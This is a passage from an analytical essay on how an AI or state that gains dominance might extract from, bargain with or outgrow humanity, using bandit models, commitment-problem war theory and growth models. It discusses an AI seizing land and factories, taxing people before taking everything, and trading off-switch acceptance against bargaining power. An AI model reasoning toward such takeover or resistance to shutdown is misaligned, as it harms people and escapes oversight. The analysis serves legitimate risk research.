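| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best rate for the stronger party is 50%. At that rate, half of the possible output is never produced, and people end up with a quarter of what they could have had. This is better for them than losing everything, but much worse than trade.

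The rate also depends on how strongly people respond. If output is 100 × (1 − *t*)ᵃ, where a larger *a* means that people cut back more when they keep less, the controller's best rate is 1 ÷ (1 + *a*). With *a* = 1, this gives the 50% in the table. People who must work to eat can't cut back much, so their *a* is smaller and the controller's best rate is higher. With *a* = 0.25, the controller takes 80%, gets about 53 units and leaves people with 13.

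Spending on public services follows a similar rule. A controller that takes half of output gets back only half of what a new road adds, so it builds the road only if each unit spent raises output by at least two units. It neglects projects that return less, even if they would benefit the country as a whole.

Azfar and McGuire prove that if such a ruler lets a region tax itself to fund its own services, a democratic regional government will choose not to, because the ruler's tax is already higher than the region's voters would want.

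### How patient the monopolist must be

A controller could instead take everything at once. If it seized all 50 units that people had produced expecting to keep half, and got only 5 in each later year, restraint would require a δ of at least 0.56, the same as for skimming. If it also seized mines and buildings worth another 150 units to it, it would need a δ of at least 0.90 to prefer taxing. Olson similarly argues that kings gain by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would yield during their reign, so a ruler with no reason to care about next year behaves like a roving bandit.

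Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups, but a long life isn't enough to make patience worthwhile. If a rival or a newer model has a 20% chance of displacing the AI each year, the AI's δ can't be higher than 0.8. Productive uses for what it seizes could also lower its δ. If the AI could double its stock of factories in a year, it would value a unit next year at only half a unit now. Its δ would then be 0.5, below even the lower threshold, though it might care about the distant future as much as the present.

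Thompson also warns that training AI systems to care only about the short term could backfire, since an impatient AI with great power would take more than a patient one. This is consistent with Carlsmith's point that an assistant with a five-minute goal has no use for a takeover, because a short horizon makes a system less likely to seek power but more destructive if it already has power.

### Payment before production

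Thompson's third extension also removes the long-term stake by giving the AI only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many other AIs have claims on the same zinc. This time people move first by deciding how much to produce, and they can choose to make only what they need to live.

The idea comes from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), a study of west central Africa in the late nineteenth century. Armed caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, travelled inland to get ivory, rubber and beeswax for export. They controlled the supply of guns, and the villagers could neither outfight nor outrun them. So the villagers kept little worth stealing. They left the rubber in the forest until a caravan paid for it in advance, usually with goods such as cloth, alcohol and tobacco, which villagers soon used up. Once a caravan had paid, it had a reason to keep its debtors alive and protect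 them from other caravans. By the end of the century, Angola alone was exporting close to $4 million of legitimate goods from the interior each year.

In Thompson's version, an AI that faces people living at subsistence can steal their few possessions, ignore them, or pay now for zinc that it will receive later. If receiving the zinc is worth 10 to it and ignoring the people is worth 6, it pays in advance as long as it values later delivery at least 60% as much as immediate delivery. Otherwise it leaves them alone and they stay poor.

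Two details of the model weaken this result. First, people who take the payment and then fail to deliver save no work, so they always deliver. Real debtors would save the work, so they would deliver only if the AI's retaliation hurt them more than the work would. Second, Thompson changes his ranking of the payoffs. In the monopolist game, robbing a discouraged population is still worth more to the AI than paying the market price, but in the credit game it is worth less. Under the monopolist game's ranking, the AI would never offer credit, so the result requires that people can reduce what there is to steal much further than that game supposes.

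Leeson's evidence suggests that the method worked for ivory, rubber and wax, which still had to be collected, but not for slaves or livestock, which already existed and could be seized. Travellers rarely mentioned such credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were the main export. When one chief failed to repay a trader named Hassani, the trader seized ten men and ten goats. Much of what a superintelligence might want, such as land, power stations and chip factories, also already exists and could be seized.

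The terms villagers got also depended on competition among buyers. Leeson notes that a caravan with a monopoly could have left villagers barely better off than they would have been without trade. In a place where villagers had other buyers, one European traveller complained that he could not afford their prices.

### What the worst outcome requires

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, requires three conditions at once: humans cannot impose credible sanctions, they have no exit, and the AI is myopic.

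His idea of avoiding catastrophe is modest. Even if the AI enslaved humanity, he argues, a patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education whenever these increased what it could extract. His argument is about whether people would survive and keep something, and it does little to show that they would keep their freedom. The 50% tax in the example is coercion, even if it is stable.

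The conclusion also requires a fourth condition, that people produce something the AI wants and cannot make itself with fewer resources. Thompson's games mostly assume this. Without this condition, patience gives the AI no reason to preserve people's output, and it loses nothing if they carry out a threat to stop work.

In Olson's example from prehistory, hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own subsistence to justify guarding them. Slavery became profitable once farming raised what a captive could produce. Advanced AI could reverse that change by making people's work worth less than their upkeep.

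### Comparative advantage and its limits

Thompson's answer is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour the AI can refine 100 kilos of zinc or build 1,000 machine parts, while a person can refine one kilo or build one part. To refine a kilo, the AI gives up ten parts it could have built, while the person gives up only one. If they trade at five parts per kilo, the AI gives up half as many parts for its zinc, and the person gets five parts for an hour's work instead of one.

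Thompson suggests that a superintelligence would leave zinc to humans because it would have better uses for its computing power, such as interstellar engineering. This is plausible while the AI's time is scarce, but the price of ten parts per kilo came from that scarcity. If the AI can build another machine to refine zinc, the relevant cost is that of running the machine.

Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade will benefit both sides, but not that the weaker side will earn enough to live on. Suppose a person needs 100 units of energy a day to live, counting the land that grows their food, and refines 10 kilos of material in that time. If a new machine can refine 10 kilos using 2 units, nobody will pay the person more than 2 units for a day's work. The person still has a comparative advantage in something and is better off earning 2 units than none, but needs 100 to survive.

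Competition for land and energy makes this worse. The 100 units that support one person, who produces 10 kilos of zinc, could instead run fifty machines that produce 500 kilos. Anyone who wanted zinc could therefore outbid the farmer for the land, and the price of food would rise as wages fell.

People who owned land could still live well by farming it or charging the machines a high rent, so survival would depend more on property than on work. But property is secure only if the controller respects it, and the controller would get fifty times as much zinc from the land without the people. Its encompassing interest would therefore be in the land. Olson compares his stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, but a rancher who found a much better use for the pasture would get rid of the cattle.

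Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but might do enormous damage as a by-product. He also thinks humans could bribe it to stop, though it is unclear what they could offer. An AI that wants nothing they produce might still want their land, but it could take that without bargaining.

The four conditions can also hold for a while and then fail. AI systems now depend on people to run mines, power grids and chip factories, so Thompson's case for restraint is strongest early on. But he compares only two plans, taxing forever and stealing from the start. Even a patient controller that expected machines to replace people within ten years could tax people for nine years and take everything in the tenth.

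### When the controller is human

Thompson's first two protections apply at least as well to a company or a head of government as to an AI. Courts can jail a chief executive, customers can go to a competitor, and people can leave the country. Leeson's example already involved human traders. But human rulers differ from the patient monopolist in how long they expect to rule and in what they want.

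Rulers grow old and can lose office, which shortens their time horizon. *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance* (McGuire, 2015) states that its version of the model leaves out both the ruler's time horizon and the cost of staying in power. Leaving out that cost matters because a ruler who takes heavily may provoke a revolt.

CORE Econ's *Leibniz 22.2.2*, a mathematical supplement to an economics course, models a dictator whose rule gets shorter as he raises taxes. Suppose he would last 20 years if he took nothing for himself, and he loses one year in office for every 2 units a year he takes. He collects the most in total by taking 20 units a year for ten years. If he took 30, he would last only five years and end up with less. This restraint doesn't require goodwill, but it disappears if an AI security force makes revolt hopeless. Rulers are similarly limited by their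 dependence on the people who carry out their orders.

Human rulers often want things besides revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) doubts Olson's theory for this reason, citing Stalin and Mao as dictators who did not behave like profit-maximisers. Olson himself thought that the harm autocrats do to society came mostly from their appetite for military power, prestige and more territory. A controller who wanted to remake society might accept a ruinous fall in output that a paperclip-maker would avoid.

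Some human controllers, however, would share in the damage from heavy taking. McGuire and Olson show that a ruling majority takes less than an autocrat because its members also earn money in the market, and that if they earn a large enough share of all income, they take nothing for themselves. In the numerical example, a ruling group that earned a third of what people keep would do best with a rate of 25% instead of 50%, and one that earned half would choose zero. A government answerable to most of its citizens could be in that position, but a faction of twelve people could not. Even a broad group would lose this reason for restraint if its income came from machines that worked equally well whether or not everyone else had stopped working.

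Unlike Thompson's AI, most people also care about somebody besides themselves. This might matter more as the controller gets richer. If feeding everyone took a hundredth of a percent of its output, even a weak wish to keep them alive could be enough to make the controller do it, though nothing in the economics would require the controller to include everyone.

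## Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

A controller that intends to leave others alone still has to convince them before it gains the power to do otherwise. If they don't believe it, they may attack while they can still win.

Suppose two states, a leader and a follower in AI, must divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. The leader is the controller, but its AI has not yet made it the stronger state. If they fought now, the follower would have a 60% chance of winning. The winner would take both prizes, and each side would suffer losses worth 0.1.

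Fighting now is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 to the follower and 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.7 to the leader. Peace leaves 2 to divide, so both would do better with a split in Fearon's bargaining range, such as 1.2 for the follower and 0.8 for the leader. But no court can make either state keep a two-year agreement.

By next year, the leader's AI will have cut the follower's chance of winning to 5%. Fighting will then be worth 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 to the follower, so it will have no reason to fight even if the leader offers it nothing. The most the leader can do now is hand over all of this year's prize. That is worth 1.0 to the follower, but it expects 1.1 from fighting now, so it fights.

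If the follower's chance of winning fell only to 30%, fighting next year would still be worth 0.2 to it, and the leader would have to offer at least that much. Peace could then give the follower up to 1.2, so a deal would be possible.

| Follower's chance of winning next year | What it can get next year | Most it can get from peace | What it does now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 1.5 | Makes a deal |
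| 30% | 0.2 | 1.2 | Makes a deal |
| 20% | 0.1 | 1.1 | Is indifferent |
| 5% | 0 | 1.0 | Fights |

Both states in this example know the odds and would be better off at peace, but they fight because the leader can't bind itself to share next year's prize. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* traces several kinds of war to this mechanism, including preventive wars, surprise attacks by a side that gains from striking first, and disputes over territory that would strengthen whoever held it. In each case, power shifts substantially in a short time.

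The 5% case does depend on the leader dictating next year's terms. Powell assumes only that a state won't accept less than it could get by fighting. Next year, fighting would be worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 to the leader, so it could credibly promise the follower up to 0.15. Peace could then give the follower 1.15, just enough to avoid war. But if fighting cost each side only 0.05, the follower would expect 1.15 from fighting now and could get at most 1.10 from peace, so it would fight no matter who set next year's terms.

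Powell also analyses states that bargain over a prize every year without end. If both are very patient, the follower prefers war when

Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the fall in its chance of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a fall of more than 11 percentage points is enough. If war destroys half of it, no fall is large enough. An all-out nuclear war would destroy at least that much, but an attack on a few data centres might look far cheaper to a government that expected the fighting to stay limited.

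Speed matters too. With *d* at a tenth, a sudden fall of 55 points meets the condition, but ten yearly falls of 5.5 points do not, because the leader can compensate the follower at each step. (The follower ends up just as weak either way.)

Powell describes another reason to fight, which applies even without a shift in power. A state must pay for weapons every year to deter a rival, and it may prefer a single war if it expects the war to cost less. A government that saw no end to an AI arms race might reason this way.

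### Ways to make a promise credible

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not trample them, even if its AI made that easy. They identify two obstacles. The "power shift problem" is that promises and penalties must still work after the United States has become far stronger. A fine that would hurt today might mean little to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger. The "type shift problem" is that the people in charge, or their aims, can change. A rival might trust the current president and still fear the next one, or fear how great power would change the current one.

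Suppose a preventive war would leave the United States 10 units worse off, and its rival can't tell whether the American government is aggressive or restrained. An aggressive government would gain 50 units by dominating the rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing.

A country could promise restraint publicly, so that breaking the promise would damage its reputation. Political scientists call this "tying hands", and the government suffers the damage only if it breaks its word. If an aggressive government stood to gain 50 units by breaking the promise, damage worth 5 would still leave it 45 ahead. The promise would restrain it only if the damage were worth at least 50. Patell and Guest doubt the damage would be that large, since American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, and other countries would have little power to punish a dominant state.

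Another option is a sunk cost, which the government pays immediately whatever it does later. Sunk costs work as signals when only a sincere government would pay them. But a restrained government would pay up to 10 units to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 60, because it would also get its chance to trample the rival. An aggressive government would therefore pay any sunk cost that a restrained one would. The same is true of a cost that the government commits itself to paying every year.

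Patell and Guest think more highly of deposits that the United States would lose by breaking its promise. It could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. This safeguard doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the United States. But the chips would have to be worth more than the gains from aggression, and an American government strong enough to overpower its rivals might also be strong enough to take the chips back.

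The surest promise would be one that its maker could not break. Patell and Guest call this a "foreclosure guarantee". For example, the United States might build only AI systems that refused to help it attack other countries. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. The rival would also have to check that the known systems would refuse and that no secret systems existed. Even then, a system that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help to build a successor that didn't refuse.

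Similar difficulties affect "active shields", an idea Patell and Guest take from the engineer Eric Drexler. These are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. The owner might make such a weapon detect an attack that never happened, while an enemy might hide a real one from it. A weapon that shut down when it crossed a border would be easier to make trustworthy, because it would only need to detect its own location.

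The measures the United States could take soon are weaker. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how its AI systems should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more say over first strikes. A law giving Congress that say would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. An attack by AI systems might involve no members of the armed forces and end within hours, so this definition might not cover it. New rules on AI weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were close. Patell and Guest think that no single measure would be enough, but that several together might be.

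### How uncertainty helps

More hopefully, they find that rivals may need less reassurance than in the hardest case, because a rival might doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will gain one, or that it would use that advantage for conquest.

Suppose that losing its independence would do the rival 100 units of harm, and that a preventive war would do it 20 units of harm and certainly remove the threat. The rival gains by attacking if it thinks the chance of losing its independence is above 20%. If it were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, and thought the United States 60% likely to use it, American promises would have to cut that 60% to below 20%. But if it put each of the three doubtful steps at 60%, its overall estimate would be only 21.6%. Promises that lowered its estimate for the last step to 55% would then be enough to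 prevent an attack.

A promise may not need to last forever either. If the rival expects to catch up in five years, it needs to believe in American restraint only until then.

This helps most while AI's military value remains speculative, but that uncertainty could shrink as the technology advances. Avoiding war would then depend more on promises of restraint, just as they became harder to believe. Powell's reading of the 1930s shows how better information can bring war closer. Britain made concessions to Hitler while unsure what he wanted, and became more willing to fight as it grew more confident that nothing it could accept would satisfy him.

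The political scientist Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view in an essay collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) She thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states misjudge each other's capabilities, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. That is reasonable if wars come from misjudgment, but in Powell's account a sudden change in power can cause a war even between states that judge each other perfectly. A transparent but slower race would address both dangers better, since it would reduce misjudgment and give states time to renegotiate.

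### Would a rival really attack?

Patell and Guest report that experts differ widely on how likely preventive war is. They place Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and his co-authors at the high end, and researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, at the low end.

Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a system of deterrence based on the threat of attack, in which states would hold back from a dangerous bid for superintelligence because their rivals could sabotage it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to great powers threatening each other in this way and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. In a later piece, Hendrycks and a colleague write that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest reply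 that the piece doesn't consider whether a state could deliberately build that trust.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that might tempt a state to go to war over AGI, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. In his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025) sums up RAND's answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". He points out that this creates a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because explaining how much could change because of AI might help officials prepare but might also give them a reason to attack.

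Part of this disagreement is therefore about what leaders will believe. Powell's condition describes what a government would do if it were sure that its chance of winning was about to collapse, but it doesn't estimate how many governments will ever be sure of that. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, adds that a state might attack because it wrongly feared that a rival would soon be able to disarm it.

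Mueller describes three ways to avert such attacks: making them likely to fail, threatening retaliation, and offering rewards for peace. Threatening retaliation works poorly against sabotage or a cyberattack, because the victim may not know whom to punish. In a later paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose another approach. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, whether or not it leads in AI. In the two-year example, such preparation might raise the follower's chance of winning next year from 5% to 30%, in which case it would have no need to fight this year.

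### Restraint in building

All the promises discussed so far concern how a state would use a decisive advantage. States could also agree not to build the AI that would provide one. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing to superintelligence should prefer such an agreement.

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. But a rival that knows this has a strong reason to attack before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not know what superintelligence would do, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could hide its project, but the data centres and energy use would probably reveal it. Or its rivals might think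 they had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be too close to leave much time for safety.

They conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. The table uses their illustrative numbers.

| Payoff to a state | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

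With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. This requires very little trust, but the threshold depends on the value of being the only one to hold back. Katzke and Futerman themselves treat being at an adversary's mercy as a worst-case outcome. If holding back alone were worth −100 instead of 0, a state would have to be 93% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself.

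The value of racing alone matters even more. A government that thought it could control superintelligence and would enjoy dominance might put that value at 15. It would then do better to race whatever its rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race although both would prefer that neither did. Katzke and Futerman reject this because they think a race risks war, loss of control of the AI and the end of liberal democracy in the winning country. They also assume that governments care mainly about survival. A government with larger ambitions, or more confidence in its engineers, might disagree. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding shared risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

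Another of their examples shows what an agreement would have to achieve. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds, but it would prefer to hold back if inspections could bring the chance of China building below 10%.

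Researchers disagree about whether inspectors could do this. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, think civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to look into both military and economic secrets. So far, the most capable AI systems have come from companies that sell them to the public, which supports Vaynman and Volpe's view.

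Even so, a promise not to build requires less trust than a promise not to conquer. If the leader in the two-year example never builds the new AI, the follower's chance of winning stays at 60%, whatever the leader later intends. Inspectors also have some hope of finding a giant data centre, but they can't check what a future president will want.

### When the rising power is an AI system

A commitment problem could also arise between people and AI systems acting for themselves. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, considers AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones and whose power roughly matches humanity's. He leaves out much stronger systems because they would lose almost nothing by fighting. He gives three main reasons why bargains might fail.

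One obstacle to a deal is that AI capabilities are hard to measure. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war. The two sides would have no earlier wars to learn from, and some familiar weapons, such as poison gas, would have no effect on computers. Uncertainty alone needn't prevent a deal, since both sides might be equally unsure, but Goldstein expects them to disagree because they would analyse evidence differently, each would have a reason to bluff, and many people might assume that AI systems would always obey.

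Promises of restraint are also hard to believe when power can shift quickly. More data and computing power make AI systems more capable, sometimes abruptly, and AI systems increasingly help improve their successors. People would therefore be in the follower's position, negotiating with a party that might soon be able to break any agreement. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent such a shift in power.

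Some obvious compromises would shift power. An AI system that people allow to improve itself a little becomes a little stronger in the next negotiation, and one that accepts an off switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation. In Saklakov's model, a bargain in which people gave up most of their ability to switch the AI off could have kept the peace, but it would also have shifted power.

But people have an advantage over most declining powers, because they decide how quickly AI improves. Sparta could not slow the growth of Athens without fighting it. Goldstein therefore recommends capping increases in AI capabilities. However, a company or state that accepted a cap might fall behind one that didn't, so a stable bargain with AI systems may depend on people first reaching one with each other.

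Goldstein's remaining reason is that neither side in a war wants to be the only one holding back, even if both would prefer a limited war to total war. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

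Human enemies have managed this with the help of what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, obvious lines that each side expects the other to recognise, such as a coastline or the ban on using nuclear weapons. Rules that protect cities and civilians work partly because both sides have cities and civilians. AI systems might have neither, so Goldstein suggests giving them territory of their own, or a place in democratic institutions. This difference may be smaller than he thinks, since AI systems rely on data centres and power stations, and an agreement to spare these in return for sparing hospitals would be easy to understand. A lack of focal points is also more a reason to expect a war to escalate than to expect one to begin.

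### Promises that AI agents could prove

AI systems might be able to make promises in ways that governments cannot. Jesse Clifton describes two of these ways in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a series that Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) introduce in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* An AI system could give its rival copies of itself to inspect until the rival understood what the system was committed to doing. Or two AI systems could jointly build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty. If the leader in the two-year example could prove that it would hand over slightly more than 0.1 next year, on top of this year's whole prize, it would not have to fear war.

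Inspection could also help each side prove its strength without giving away secrets. Each side could send a copy to examine the other's forces, on the condition that the copies reported only the chance of victory. The two sides could then hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the damage of fighting. They could even use a lottery to settle who controlled something indivisible. But the loser would have to honour the result, which is why Powell treats indivisible stakes as a commitment problem.

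Clifton gives three reasons why these methods might fail. Making a system transparent could take time, and a rival that skipped this step might pull ahead. AI systems might become able to start a destructive war before they can inspect or redesign each other. And there may be no short summary of how willing a very complex system is to fight, so a rival could find out only by running simulations that take a lot of computing power.

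Even perfectly credible commitments could lead to conflict. Suppose two AI agents are dividing 100 units. One commits to fight if it gets less than 60, and the other, unaware of this, commits to fight if it gets less than 55. Both commitments are credible, but the demands can't both be met, so the agents fight. Each had a reason to commit early, because an opponent that had not yet committed would have had to give way. An agent could protect itself from this pressure by refusing to look at the other's commitments, but if both refuse, a clash becomes more likely.

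Conditional commitments could reduce this danger. Each agent could adopt a policy of demanding 60 only if the other's policy would accept 40, and otherwise splitting the prize equally. If each can read the other's policy, they get 50 each. They still need compatible fallbacks, since one might want an equal split while the other wanted a split based on how much each had contributed. Clifton suggests a series of fallbacks, so that agents whose demands clash at one level try again at the next.

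Better tools for making commitments could even do harm if they arrived gradually. An agent that can make its promises believable can also make its threats believable. Clifton warns that agents might then threaten each other more often and have to carry out more of their threats.

These methods are most useful when AI systems act for themselves and can understand each other. People may not understand a copy that an AI system offers them for inspection. If a state controls the AI system, the system's promise binds only the system. Patell and Guest note that anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests. A government could retrain a peaceful AI system the day after its rivals inspected it, so the rivals would have to keep checking which version the government was using.

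## Gaining dominance through economic growth

A controller could end up with nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. If its economy grew faster than everyone else's for long enough, the others' share of world output could become negligible even as they got richer. In this section the controller is usually a country or a group of allied countries, because a company starts with little physical capital.

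### How a lead can widen by itself

If the leader's economy and the rest of the world's grow exponentially at the same rate, their shares of total output stay the same. For example, if the leader produces 2 units a year, everyone else together produces 1, and both grow at 3% a year, they will produce about 38 and 19 units a year after a century, and the leader's share will still be 67%.

Now suppose that the growth rate rises with output, so that an economy twice as large also grows twice as fast. The amount it adds each year is then proportional to the square of its output, *Y*:

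d*Y*/d*t* = *k* × *Y*²

Here *t* is time and *k* is a constant. An economy that starts at *Y*₀ will follow the path

*Y* = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*).

| *kt* | Leader's output | Others' output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 73% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 0.49 | 100 | 1.96 | 98% |

If the leader initially grew at 3% a year, *k* would be 0.015 and the leader would reach the last row after about 33 years. Little change would be visible for most of that time.

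The formula could describe only a limited period of acceleration, because at *kt* = 0.5 it gives the leader infinite output. Long before that, growth would run into limits on energy, materials or how fast a machine can build another machine.

If two countries follow the same path of accelerating growth, the leader stays the same number of years ahead, but the ratio between their economies grows. In a Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, Tom Davidson gives the example of a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's. At 3% growth, that is a lead of 14 years. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as its rival's.

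### Why growth might speed up

World economic growth has accelerated greatly over the past 10,000 years, though output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains both facts with one theory. For most of history, more output meant more people, who produced more output and inventions. This feedback loop ended when richer societies began to have fewer children. AI that could do all human work, including physical work through robots, would restore the loop, because a country could then use its output to build more workers.

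Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect this to speed up growth much. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive, but concludes that nobody should be very confident of explosive growth. It leaves open how strictly governments would regulate AI and how severe the physical bottlenecks would be.

Some researchers have estimated how fast a fully automated economy could copy itself. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others, and finds that physical output would double roughly every year. Damon Binder gets the same result from such tables in a Forethought interview, *How fast is post AGI growth*, but this adds little independent support because the method is the same. *The industrial explosion* also estimates yearly doubling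 for robot factories built with present technology, after an earlier stage in which human workers directed by AI raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

Even if output doubled every year, countries that got the robots on the same day would keep the same shares of world output, because they would all be growing exponentially at the same rate. A leader would pull ahead only if it started earlier or if doubling times kept getting shorter. Starting earlier might be enough. If a country with a quarter of world output doubled its output every year while the others didn't grow, its share would pass half after 19 months and 90% in under five years.

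### Starting with half of the world economy

Davidson first argues that a country could outgrow the world because growth will accelerate in this way. He then considers what might prevent this acceleration from making one country dominant.

The first obstacle is that countries that trade freely grow together, so what matters is the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries while they kept trading with each other, the growth formula would start with the United States at 1 and the rest of the world at 3, and by *kt* = 0.3 the American share would have fallen below 5%. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output.

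Davidson thinks that a leader in AI could gain dominance through economic growth. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If the United States increased its output eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be about 70%. If China did so instead, its share would be about two thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries, and other countries still produced 92% of the world's output at the end of it.

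The US Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries' economies grew faster than the rest. It describes the Trump administration as laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance" through faster innovation, new infrastructure and deregulation. Those policies might raise American output, but they don't stop the technology from spreading to other countries.

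An alliance could start sooner, because by Davidson's figures the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce just over half of world output. But its members would have to worry that some of them could later outgrow the rest. If 51 of 100 equal parties can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can outgrow the other 25. America's allies would have particular reason to worry, because the United States produces about half of the alliance's output and might need only a small further gain to outgrow them too.

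Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold an alliance together, that AI might help its members make binding commitments, or that they might take the risk. This is less of a problem for a single country, because its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away. Shared ideology is a weaker answer if governments change, as Patell and Guest's "type shift problem" suggests.

### Copying

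Davidson thinks the strongest objection is that inventing a technology is harder than copying it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technologies. He thinks AI may be especially easy to copy. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power to answer, and he believes the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Foreign developers can also train their models on the answers of any AI system that is for sale, and foreign engineers can take apart any robot.

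*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) represents copying with a simple rule. Each month, the follower makes some progress through its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the gap in capability between itself and the leader. If both countries' research runs at a steady pace, the gap settles at

(leader's monthly progress − follower's own monthly progress) ÷ fraction copied.

Suppose the leader advances by 2 points a month, while the follower gains 1 point a month from its own research and closes 5% of the gap each month by copying. The gap settles at 20 points, which is ten months of the leader's progress. If AI then doubled the speed of research in both countries, the gap would grow to 40 points. The follower would still be ten months behind, because the leader would be advancing twice as fast. If AI also doubled the speed of copying, to 10% of the gap a month, the gap would stay at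 20 points.

So it matters a lot whether AI speeds up copying as much as inventing. One view is that it won't, because spying, leaking and taking products apart all happen at a human pace. If the leader's economy moved a hundred times faster than normal, foreign engineers who needed a year to understand a product would learn to make something long obsolete. Espionage might also become harder, since AI systems in a data centre would replace most of the people who could leak secrets.

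The opposing view is that followers would have AI engineers too, and that these could copy the leader's technology faster than they could invent it because they would start with more clues. Both views could be right about different followers. Those that could buy or build AI close to the best would keep up reasonably well, but those that relied on human engineers would not. A leader that wanted to outgrow the world might therefore lose more of its advantage through its own companies selling AI abroad than through foreign spying.

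The faster economies grow, the more a given lead matters. If output doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader's economy 1.4 times as large as that of an otherwise equal rival. If output doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as large. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued by analogy with historical cases that a lead could be decisive even if AI progress were gradual. These calculations support his conclusion if growth becomes fast enough, even if it accelerates smoothly.

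Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort, because it would have to block profitable sales. He thinks the most likely case is a US-led alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. China could lead a similar bloc. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also outgrow the world this way, since fewer companies and voters would be able to object.

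### RAND's model of a widening lead

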